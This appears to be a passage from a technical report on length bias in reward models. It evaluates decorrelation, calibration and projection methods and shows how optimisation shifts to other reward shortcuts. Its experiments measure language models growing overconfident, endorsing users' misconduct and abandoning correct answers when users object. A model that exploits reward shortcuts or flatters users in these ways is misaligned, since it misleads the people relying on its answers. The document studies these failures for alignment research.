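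Reversing which response is longer measures the effect of length without relying on raters to ignore it. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had lawyers compare legal documents that a language model had written to different standards of quality. The better documents were usually longer. For 300 comparisons, the researchers regenerated the worse document to reverse which was longer, then asked lawyers to judge again. If quality adds a points to the better document's win rate and length adds b, the rate is 50 + a + b before the reversal and 50 + a − b afterwards, so b is half the difference.

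On this model, about 66% of the lawyers' original preference above chance was associated with length. The researchers warn that this is not necessarily bias, since thorough legal work may need more words. Testing a reward model on the same pairs before and after a penalty would show how much its preference depends on length.

Tasks with checkable answers, such as the mathematics test by Fein and colleagues, need no raters. A penalty is too strong if it makes the model choose concise wrong answers over wordy correct ones. The test is a strict check of correctness, but it can't show whether the model still rewards useful detail, because the extra words add nothing to a correct solution.

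A finding of "no significant loss" is weak evidence that accuracy was preserved, because a small test may miss a real loss. Fein and colleagues instead use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than a chosen margin. Their length correction lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the test ruled out a loss of five points. That margin would be too wide for noisy preference labels. In the earlier calculation, a 4.3-point fall in accuracy on such labels corresponded to a 14.8-point loss in gold accuracy.

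Other cues also need tests in both directions. Fein and colleagues could not stop reward models from favouring a user's wrong suggestion without reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other harm. A test with only wrong suggestions would have missed the reduced agreement with correct ones.

### Planting a shortcut

An experimenter who plants a shortcut knows that the cue has no effect on quality. The cue predicts the labels in the training data but not in the test data.

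Yang and colleagues planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" at the start of 80% of the assistant's messages in a set of conversations, and fine-tuned a language model on them. They then added the phrase to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in HH-RLHF, and trained reward models on the result. In the test pairs, they added it to preferred and rejected responses alike with a probability of 30%.

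These percentages determine how much an ideal fit to the labels would reward the phrase. The phrase appears in only the preferred response in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of training pairs, and in only the rejected response in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When it appears in just one response, it multiplies that response's odds of being preferred by 16, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry bonus of log 16 ≈ 2.77, whereas the correct bonus is zero.

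The table shows accuracy on HH-RLHF and average accuracy on four other datasets. Each figure in brackets is the change from a model trained by the same method on the original data.

| Reward model | Told about the phrase | HH-RLHF | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 59.2% (−11.4) | 53.9% (−5.8) |
| GoalRM | No | 62.2% (−8.9) | 56.9% (−3.8) |
| InfoRM | No | 66.8% (−4.0) | 57.3% (−2.5) |
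| ODIN | Yes | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | Yes | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | No | 70.6% (−1.7) | 61.2% (−1.1) |

The ordinary model lost more accuracy than its reliance on the phrase alone would explain. If the researchers added the phrase to the two test responses independently, exactly one response has it in 42% of pairs. A model that always chose the response with the phrase would be right in half of those pairs. If it kept its original accuracy of 70.6% on the rest, it would score about 62% overall, but the ordinary model scored 59.2%. It probably also learned less about content. Once a model gives the phrase its full bonus, a training pair in which only the preferred response has the phrase produces a gradient of about 0.06 instead of 0.5, if the responses are otherwise equal.

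Removing the adversary from CausalRM lowered its accuracy on HH-RLHF from 70.6% to 67.3%, so the adversary helped, despite the theoretical objection to it. Removing the limit on the information that reaches the reward head made little difference (70.1%). Removing the limit on the other part of the hidden state lowered accuracy to 63.9%, and removing both limits lowered it to 46.0%.

Yang and colleagues did not report how models trained on the original data performed on the altered test pairs, so some of each drop may come from the altered test itself. They also did not report how much results on this test varied between runs. A small drop can also mean that a model had little accuracy to lose. InfoRM fell by only 0.4 points on one of the other datasets, but it had started at 50.4%.

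Ng and colleagues planted "Yes, you are right." in 80% of the relevant training examples. They compared each method with two better reference points: an oracle reward model trained without the planted phrase, and a model that assigned random scores. They also varied how often the phrase predicted the right answer in the test data, from 10% to 80%, and repeated each test eight times. Their method, CARD, stayed within 5 points of the oracle throughout, while the ordinary model was sometimes more than 15 points away.

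In the other test, where the shortcut was a product feature mentioned in shoe reviews, the random model had the lowest bias of all because random scores do not depend on anything. But its lowest accuracy was only 49%, compared with 60% for CARD. A low bias score is therefore of little use unless accuracy is clearly above chance.

Ng and colleagues also trained a reward model on the variables that CARD had set aside as spurious. A similar test works for the length head that ODIN discards. On length-matched pairs, a head that encodes only length should be about 50% accurate. If it does better, some signal about quality has ended up in the discarded head.

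A fixed phrase is an easy target because its wording never changes and it adds no value, whereas length may add some. A more demanding test generates labels from a known formula, such as a trusted quality score plus a length bonus. The experimenter runs it once with quality scores unrelated to length and once with scores that rise with length. If the total is the same in both runs, the labels are too, as in the two-case model, and the test shows which assumption about quality and length is built into the method.

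### Interpreting the results together

The table shows the results to expect when the original reward model overrates length and some longer responses are genuinely better. Each entry describes the change after adding the penalty.

| Test | Only the shortcut removed | Signal removed too | Shortcut hidden | Nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation with length | Falls, but not necessarily to zero | Falls | Falls | Same |
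| Within-prompt dependence on length | Falls to the level that quality justifies | Falls below that level | Same | Same |
| Dependence compared with the swapped-length placebo | Lower | Lower | Same | Same |
| Padded version against the original | No longer favoured | No longer favoured, or penalised | Still favoured | Still favoured |
| Longer version with useful content against the original | Still favoured | Favoured less often | Still favoured | Still favoured |
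| Accuracy on length-matched pairs | Same | Same or lower | Same | Same |
| Label accuracy | Usually falls | Falls | Same | Same |
| Gold accuracy | Rises | Falls, or rises less than it could | Same | Same |

The pooled correlation is the only measure that differs between a hidden shortcut and no change at all, and it makes the hidden shortcut look like a success. The clearest sign of lost preference signal is that the reward model no longer gives higher scores for useful additions.

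To claim that a penalty reduced a reward model's reliance on length, developers need at least a within-prompt measurement, the two-head model without the penalty, a placebo penalty of equal strength, and several paired seeds. To claim that the shortcut is gone, they also need the non-linear prediction test and padded rewrites.

Showing that a reward model kept its genuine preference signal after decorrelation requires stable accuracy on length-matched pairs and evidence that the model still scores longer responses higher when their extra content makes them better. The evidence about longer responses has to come from checkable answers or new labels. Removing a planted phrase shows only that the method can remove a worthless cue of that kind.

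Even together, the controls only describe how the reward model scores a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish successfully removing a bias from replacing it with another or overcorrecting it once a language model starts to optimise the reward.

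## Testing the decorrelated reward under optimisation

A fixed test set shows how a reward model scores existing responses. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning use those scores to change which responses a language model gives, and the new responses may differ from the test set in ways that nobody checked. For example, if a model shortens its answers mainly by omitting expressions of uncertainty, subtracting length from the reward makes its answers sound more certain, even if the short and long responses in the test set were equally cautious.

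Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where a correction removes one shortcut from the reward and optimisation shifts to another shortcut correlated with the first. Their analysis covers many kinds of correction, including ODIN's two heads.

### How a length correction changes other features

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). Suppose a correction lowers the reward's slope on length by a small amount δ. For any property f of a response, the average among the trained model's responses to a prompt then changes by about

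−(δ/β) · Cov(f, ℓ),

where ℓ is length and the covariance is over the trained model's responses to that prompt. The correction divides each response's weight by exp(δℓ/β), which takes probability away from long responses and from whatever properties they tend to have.

Suppose β is 0.1, δ is 0.1 per hundred words, and the lengths of responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 50 words. The average length then falls by about 25 words. If stated confidence has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of −0.4 with length, average confidence rises by 0.02. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.2 with length, average quality falls by 0.1.

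Confidence rises because this language model's shorter responses are more confident. This can happen even if the reward model doesn't reward confidence itself. The same correction would leave confidence unchanged in a language model whose short and long responses are equally confident.

Length varies with other biases in real responses. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people who, according to other users, had behaved badly. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter (95% interval 109 to 140) after adjusting for the model and the prompt. By the formula, penalising length would make such endorsements more common. But the link depends on how sycophancy is measured. When the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, siding with the poster was not reliably associated with length.

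### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two language models trained from the same starting model with the same β, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They look at the changes in average true reward, meaning what the developer wants, and in the average of every shortcut feature the correction did not target.

| Average true reward | Other shortcut features unchanged | At least one other shortcut feature changes |
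|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Contaminated success is easy to mistake for success because quality improves while another bias changes unnoticed. The "no effect" label can also mislead, since the correction may have changed something not on the list. The KL divergence between the two trained models shows whether they differ at all.

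The definition counts any increase or decrease in another shortcut. A length correction that also made responses less sycophantic and improved their quality would therefore be labelled a contaminated success, which seems too harsh. Developers should report the direction of each change along with the label.

A correction can also change category when the developer estimates it on different data. If the size of the length term comes from comparisons labelled by a language model, the corrected reward may behave differently from one based on human labels. Lamparth and colleagues recommend estimating the correction on at least two such datasets and checking that the outcome is the same.

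### Why fixed test responses cannot separate the outcomes

The main theorem holds the test responses, the reward model, the correction, the true reward and β fixed. There are then four starting models for which every score computed from the test responses is identical, but optimising them leads to four different results: success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. This is true even if the tester knows the true reward of every test response.

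The proof constructs the four cases. Each response has a length, a confidence and a quality, all normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true reward is quality alone, the reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length:

original reward = length + confidence + quality,

corrected reward = confidence + quality.

The three features are independent in the test responses, so removing length from the reward appears not to affect the other two. In each starting model's own responses, however, length may be correlated with confidence, quality or both. Training on a linear reward with weights c moves the average features to Σc/β, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the starting model's responses. Removing the weight of 1 on length therefore lowers average confidence and average quality by their respective correlations with length, divided by β, or raises them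 if those correlations are negative. The table uses β = 1.

| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

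Average length falls by 1 in all four cases. The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence in cases B and C, so in that version confidence falls instead of rising. This report uses a negative correlation because it matches the usual meaning of substitution, and the proof also works with it.

Adding harder pairs or more features to the test set doesn't help, because neither describes the starting model. The theorem applies to RM-Bench and to any accuracy, win rate or correlation computed on fixed responses. But it proves only that bad cases exist, not how common they are. In practice, fixed tests do partly predict results under optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n selection and 0.61 with results under reinforcement learning.

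*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, reports that reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good language models after reinforcement learning. Results dropped significantly when the reward model and the language model came from different base models, and even top-scoring reward models often failed to help then.

The theorem also requires the test responses to differ from the starting model's own. If the responses come from the starting model and β is known, a developer can weight each one by exp(r/β), normalise the weights within each prompt, and estimate the trained model's averages without training it. This estimate works only under mild optimisation. If scores within a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to β, the effective sample size is about 37% of the actual number of responses. If the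 standard deviation is three times β, it is about 1/8,000 of that number.

### What is enough to separate them

A second theorem states that responses from both trained models are enough to determine the outcome, given the true reward and a list that separates shortcut features from relevant ones. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by exactly these measurements. The proof doesn't depend on how the developer carried out the correction, so the theorem also covers language models trained by direct preference optimisation.

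The theorem also assumes that rewards and features are bounded, that no listed feature is redundant, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. The last condition can fail for counts such as exclamation marks, because a very short response can contain only a few.

Averages over finite samples vary by chance, so Lamparth and colleagues treat changes within the margin of error as zero. The longer the list of features, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to change when none has. With ten independent features and a 5% error rate for each, that chance is about 40%. A stricter threshold for each feature makes these false alarms rarer but also makes real substitution harder to detect.

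### A length penalty that lowered factual accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated substitution in an experiment with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with a Skywork reward model, using the reward

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens)/100,

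with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four random seeds for each. They then tested the models on two sets of questions. TriviaQA asks for factual answers in the model's own words, and the models also stated how likely each answer was to be right. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
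| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

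The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the models trained with λ = 8 were more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes. The results for λ = 4 are in the same direction but are too uncertain to count as evidence on their own.

Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell by 0.15. Average confidence rose by only 0.04.

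The experiment doesn't establish why accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that reward models give higher scores to confident wording and that a length penalty discourages hedging, so training makes responses more confident. They did not measure whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence in the new responses. Nor did they count refusals, though they think an increase is unlikely. The penalty may instead have damaged the model's ability to answer factual questions, with the small rise in confidence as a side effect.

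The penalties of 4 and 8 points per hundred tokens may also have been much larger than needed to cancel the reward model's length bias. They were fixed numbers, not estimates of how much the model relied on length. In a separate test on responses from a smaller language model, the same reward model had a within-prompt correlation with length of only 0.13.

Another possible cause is that GRPO compares each response's score with the group average. Suppose four responses score 2.0, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.0, and have 200, 240, 160 and 200 tokens. The second is above the average of 1.5, so training reinforces it. With a penalty of 0.5 per hundred tokens, the scores become 1.0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0, with an average of 0.5. Training now discourages the second response and reinforces the third, which had been below average.

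Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, applied an existing method that rescales rewards by length to stored groups of responses and found that it reversed the direction of reinforcement for 11.73% of them. When they first reduced the scores to two values, the figure was 0.30%. They also trained models with a method that cannot cause reversals, because it adds a bonus only to shorter responses that already score above average. With responses about 30% shorter, this method kept 98% to 102% of the quality gained from reinforcement learning, while two methods that put length into the reward kept 68% to 76%.

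These results suggest that responses can be shorter without being much worse, and that a penalty inside the reward can do avoidable damage. But if the original score overrates length, a correction should reverse some of the choices that depended on length, so not every reversal is a mistake.

The GRPO experiment shows that correcting a reward for length can cause this kind of harm, but it is uncertain how far the result applies to two-head models such as ODIN and its successors. A fixed penalty changes only the score's slope on length, whereas a two-head model learns a new quality score, which could depend on confidence more or less than the ordinary score did. The new score may also keep much of the ordinary score's bias towards length, as ODIN's quality head did on OpenAssistant, and so put less pressure on the language model to be brief.

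### Best-of-64 selection with two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections for trained reward models. The calibration described earlier subtracts a fitted curve of score against length. A projection developed by Fein and colleagues removes a direction linked to length from the hidden states. For each prompt, they used five reward models, with and without each correction, to select the best of 64 responses from a small Llama model.

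The calibration nearly eliminated the pooled correlation with length on AlpacaEval, but the average absolute correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The length-adjusted win rates in the table compare the responses chosen with a correction to those chosen without it, so 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, before → after calibration | Win rate with calibration | Win rate with projection | School mathematics accuracy, before → after calibration |
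|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% → 66.2% |

Responses chosen with the calibrated reward were significantly worse for two reward models and significantly better for two others. The pooled correlation did not predict these differences, and the within-prompt correlation did not predict them reliably. After calibration, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest preference for short responses, yet it had the highest win rate of the five models. The projection moved AllenAI-Llama-8B's within-prompt correlation almost to zero, from −0.061 to −0.011, but its win rate was the lowest in the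 table. Measuring length dependence correctly therefore cannot replace examining the selected responses.

The calibration had only small effects on win rates, which stayed within 1.8 points of parity. The adjustment for length is also imperfect. In one earlier study, the same model's adjusted win rate varied between 23% and 29% when it was asked for responses of different lengths. Lamparth and colleagues used the calibration's default strength throughout and did not measure confidence or sycophancy in the selected responses. The two significant losses could therefore be due to either overcorrection or substitution.

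### Thirty published methods

The same researchers reviewed 30 works on reducing reward biases, and none reported enough to establish success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two comes from the best-of-64 tests above. Twelve others reported better responses after optimisation but did not track enough untargeted features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of optimised responses.

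ODIN and FiMi-RM are among the twelve. The study that introduced ALBM is among the five, because the language model trained with the study's length-balanced baseline lost to the one trained with the ordinary reward. ALBM itself improved responses, but its tests did not track untargeted features either. ODIN improved win rates at matched length in its original test, but Kim and colleagues later tested it on a smaller language model and found a lower adjusted win rate than with an ordinary reward (12.2% against 19.0%). Their ODIN-trained model was also worse than before training, so the training run may simply have failed.

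One of the five failures shows that lost quality doesn't always come from reducing the reward's dependence on length too much. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the RLCD data by length, the reward model's correlation with length barely changed, but the language model trained with it won only 44% of comparisons against the ordinary version. The balancing also discarded training pairs, which may have made the reward model worse in general.

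None of the 30 works measured confidence after optimisation, although confidence is one of the features a length correction is most likely to disturb. Some of these methods may still have worked cleanly.

### Running the test

Best-of-n selection takes the least compute, so it is a sensible first test. The developer samples 64 responses per prompt from each of two starting models, preferably from different model families, and selects the best response using the original reward and then the corrected one. Because the samples are the same, any difference between the selections comes from the correction. Repeating this with n = 4, 16 and 64 shows whether a side effect grows as selection becomes stronger.

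Reinforcement learning can produce responses that the starting model would almost never write, so the next step should be short training runs with each reward, using several seeds. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Formatting, hedging and refusals are also worth tracking. The covariance formula can help identify other properties, because any property that varies strongly with length among the starting model's responses to the same prompt is likely to change when the correction changes length.

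The measure of quality should not share the reward model's weaknesses. Questions with checkable answers are best where they exist, and any judge should use different scoring instructions from the reward. The test also needs enough questions to detect a difference between the models. With 1,000 separate questions for each model and accuracy near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points, before allowing for variation between training runs. Asking both models the same questions usually reduces this margin.

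### Reward scale

A correction can change the trained model by changing the scale of the scores. Halving every score gap has the same effect as doubling β, so the language model stays closer to its starting point. Ranking accuracy and best-of-n selection depend only on the order of the scores, so they can't be used to detect this change.

Removing length usually reduces the spread of the scores, but it can also increase it. Suppose the reward is 0.5 × length + confidence + quality, each with a standard deviation of 1, and length has correlations of −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The variance of the score is

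0.25 + 1 + 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.25.

Without the length term it is 2, so the standard deviation rises by 26%. Length had been partly cancelling the other two features.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after a correction, and define a version of the correction that keeps the spread constant. But their measure pools all prompts, so it includes offsets that depend only on the prompt, which have no effect on the optimal policy. The standard deviation within prompts is a better measure because it excludes these offsets.

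Rescaling the corrected reward to match the original's spread can also bias the comparison. In the two-feature model, annotators judge by t = u + 0.5ℓ. Removing the length term leaves the weight on merit at 1, so the pressure towards merit is unchanged, but rescaling would raise that weight to 1.12. A fairer comparison trains with several values of β and compares the original and corrected rewards at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Some reinforcement learning software also divides scores by their standard deviation during training, which changes the effective β again, so developers should report whether theirs does.

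### The partial-removal sweep

If quality falls after a correction, the correction may have removed too much of a real bias, or it may have removed useful signal. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish these explanations by removing only part of the length term:

corrected reward = r − c · g · ℓ,

where g is the estimated reliance on length and c runs from 0 to 1. They optimise a language model with each version at the same β. If some partial correction gives higher true reward than the original, the full correction overshot. If none does, they conclude that it removed signal.

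This conclusion can be wrong when length reflects both annotators' bias and true quality. In the earlier case, each unit of length adds 0.25 to quality and annotators' bias adds another 0.25, so the reward is u + 0.5ℓ and true quality is u + 0.25ℓ. If merit (u) and length (ℓ) are independent in the starting model's responses, each with a standard deviation of 1, then a reward of u + kℓ gives an average quality of (1 + 0.25k)/β and a KL divergence of (1 + k²)/(2β²).

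| Share of the length term removed | Average quality at β = 1 | Average quality at a KL divergence of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.125 | 1.006 |
| Half | 1.063 | 1.031 |
| All | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In a sweep at fixed β, removing part of the length effect always lowers quality, which wrongly suggests that the whole effect is genuine preference signal. At equal KL divergence, quality is highest when half the effect is removed, which is the correct amount here. The original reward looks better at fixed β only because its larger scores move the language model further from its starting point. Developers should therefore run the sweep at both fixed β and equal KL divergence.

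A two-head model allows a similar sweep without retraining the reward model, although it has no single length coefficient to vary. The developer can use r_Q + (1 − c) · r_L as the reward, which equals the full score at c = 0 and the quality head alone at c = 1. If responses are best when part of the length head's score remains, that head has probably captured some useful signal. The sweep cannot detect bias that stayed in the quality head, so it complements the within-prompt tests of that head.

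### Choosing a true reward and a list of features

This approach depends on a stand-in for true reward. In the GRPO experiment, the stand-in was TriviaQA accuracy, which fell by 15 points, so the outcome was harmful substitution. MMLU accuracy did not change, so a developer who had used it instead would have called the same training runs neutral. Open-ended writing has no comparable set of right answers, and human or model judges may share the biases the correction is supposed to remove.

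Choosing which features to list as shortcuts also requires judgement. Lamparth and colleagues include stated confidence, but confidence is useful when it matches accuracy, and a correction that raised an underconfident model's confidence to match its accuracy would count as contaminated. Their definition treats a feature that carries some real information as relevant, so the method does not count movement towards it even when most of that movement is padding. They accept that this misses some cases of substitution.

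The classification compares averages, so it can miss changes that cancel. If a length correction makes a model more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones, its average confidence may stay the same while its stated confidence becomes much less useful. Splitting the results by type of prompt and comparing whole distributions would reveal this. A bias missing from the list would still go unnoticed, so a developer can claim at most that no substitution occurred among the features they measured.

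## Choosing another remedy when decorrelation costs too much

If a decorrelated reward makes responses worse, a developer can instead correct the ordinary reward model after training, change the preference data, or change how the model represents a response. Biased labels don't separate bias from quality, so each of these remedies still relies on an assumption about which part of the score to remove.

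### Subtracting a fitted length curve

The remedy that takes the least compute needs only scores and lengths. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) treat each score as a true reward plus a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias by locally weighted regression, which fits a separate straight line around each length and gives responses of similar length the most weight. They subtract this estimate from the original score to get the calibrated score. Calibrating 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

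The method assumes that the average true reward is the same at every response length. This holds in case A of the two-feature model. In case B, where longer answers really are better, the fitted curve is entirely genuine signal, so subtracting it does the same damage as decorrelation.

Calibration also fits a single curve to the responses to all prompts. In the earlier example with two prompts, the longer response to each prompt scored one point lower, but a straight line fitted to all four responses rises by 0.6 points per hundred words. Subtracting that line increases the longer response's disadvantage from 1 point to 1.6. This may be why calibration gave several newer reward models a stronger preference for short responses in the best-of-64 tests.

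Huang and colleagues calibrated 33 reward models and reduced their average absolute pooled correlation with length from 0.293 to 0.023. When they combined calibration with a fixed penalty per character, accuracy on RewardBench rose by 3.11 points on average. As a control, they counted how many pairs calibration ranked in the opposite order, and found fewer for reward models whose scores were less correlated with length. Language models trained on labels from the calibrated scores had higher length-adjusted win rates than those trained with the original scores, by about 9.5 points for Llama models and about 7 points for Gemma models.

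*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports a further test on RM-Bench, where the correct response has the richer style on Easy and the plainer style on Hard. The table also includes a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character and the study's own neuron-editing method.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
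| | Fixed penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% |
| | Calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| | Neuron editing | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| | Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| | Calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| | Neuron editing | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

Calibration made GRM almost neutral on style but reversed FsfairX's bias, so that FsfairX was 20 points more accurate on Hard than on Easy. Accuracy on Normal, where the two styles match, fell by less than two points for both models, so they kept most of their ability to judge content. A weaker correction might have worked better for FsfairX.

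### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues correct the hidden state instead of the score. For length, they collect concise and wordy correct solutions to the same mathematics problems and average the hidden states of each kind. The difference between the two averages, scaled to size 1, gives a direction p. They then remove a share α of each hidden state's component along it:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

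Since the reward is w · h + b, the new score is

r′ = r − α(w · p)(p · h).

The projection therefore subtracts a multiple of p · h, the network's internal measure of wordiness. If the reward head gives the direction p no weight (w · p = 0), the scores don't change. If that direction also carries useful information, the projection removes that too.

The table shows how often five reward models preferred a correct answer to a wrong one, before and after the projection.

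| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer wordy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The projection narrowed the gap for every model, and the four newer models lost almost no accuracy on concise answers. DeBERTa's accuracy on wordy answers fell sharply, but that accuracy had come from the answers' length rather than from preference signal, since the model did no better than chance on concise ones.

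The method also reduced the effect of hedging. Opening a correct answer by admitting uncertainty had lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and after the projection the change was under four points for every model. But the models also lost some of their justified preference for direct answers. On mathematics questions that it judged correctly, Skywork-Llama-8B had always preferred the direct correct answer to the hedged one, but after the projection it did so only 59.9% of the time.

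Results were mixed for position bias, in which a model's accuracy depends on where the correct option appears in a list. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it stayed at about 7.6 points.

The method failed for agreement with the user. On one set of questions, the projection reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one, from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model was wrong and the user was right, it also reduced how often the model switched to the user's answer, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction represents agreement in general, so removing it also reduces agreement with users who are right. A linear classifier could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of agreement from the hidden states.

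Fein and colleagues also describe model style, a tendency to reward text that resembles a particular language model's writing, as resistant to projection. Rewards had an average absolute correlation of about 0.1 with this resemblance, and up to 0.37 for individual language models. But the researchers tested projection only by measuring how well a classifier could detect style in the hidden states, not how the rewards changed. Removing one direction lowered the classifier's performance from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, where 0.5 is chance. For length, performance fell from 0.84–1.00 to 0.51–0.77. These results don't show that projection would fail for style.

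### Replacing the outputs of selected neurons

The neuron-editing method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* covers five cues: length, paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. The researchers ran 500 benchmark examples through a reward model and found the neurons whose outputs correlated most positively and most negatively with each cue. When scoring new responses, they fix those neurons at their median outputs, so the outputs no longer vary between responses.

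Fixing the outputs of selected neurons assumes that those neurons carry the cue and little else. A neuron that responds to thorough explanations would also correlate with length, and fixing its output would discard information about thoroughness.

The edits reduced accuracy on RM-Bench only slightly, but they also removed little bias. With 1.7% of its neurons edited, GRM chose the longer response as the best of five in 51.7% of cases when labelling new data, down from 54.9%, by the study's measure. For FsfairX, with only 0.085% edited, the share went from 63.2% to 63.4%. A Llama model trained on FsfairX's new labels still had a length-adjusted win rate 1.7 points higher, but a weaker preference for length can't explain this gain, which is about one standard error.

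As controls, the researchers left out each cue in turn and replaced the outputs with zeros instead of medians. Editing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would test more directly whether it matters which neurons are selected.

### Adding pairs that separate length from content

Changing the data requires retraining but can provide comparisons that ordinary datasets lack. Kim and colleagues built pairs to separate length from content, then retrained the reward model on some of them.

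Suppose the reward model prefers a long response A to a shorter response B, but the researchers' test marks the pair as length-biased because most edits to length reverse that preference. The researchers then add a training pair in which B is labelled better than A′, a version of A rewritten at B's length. They also add pairs in which A is labelled better than a version of itself with similar length but altered content.

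Both labels can be wrong. The first comes from the reward model's own reversal, not from a person, so if people preferred A for its content and the rewrite was merely clumsy, the new label teaches the model to value that content less. The second assumes that altering the content makes a response worse, but some edits add elaboration, which can improve the response. The classifier that checks the edits does not test for this. The method also treats responses as equally long if they fall in the same fifth of the length distribution, and lengths in the longest fifth can vary widely.

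Pairs of equally long responses also can't directly remove an existing length bonus. The gradient on the reward head is proportional to h⁺ − h⁻, which contains no length difference for these pairs. They strengthen the content signal, which may reduce the model's reliance on length in other pairs. Pushing the bonus down requires pairs in which a shorter response wins or ties.

*RRM* proposes adding training pairs made from existing responses, which requires no rewriting. Some of these pairs match a response to the prompt with a response taken from another prompt, and the response that belongs to the prompt wins. Both the preferred and the rejected response to each prompt appear as winners against randomly chosen opponents, so length predicts the winner no better than chance in these pairs. In other added pairs, both responses come from a different prompt, and the pair counts as a tie. For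 a tie, the derivative of the loss with respect to the reward gap Δ is σ(Δ) − 1/2, so at a gap of 0.8 the derivative is 0.19 and gradient descent shrinks the gap.

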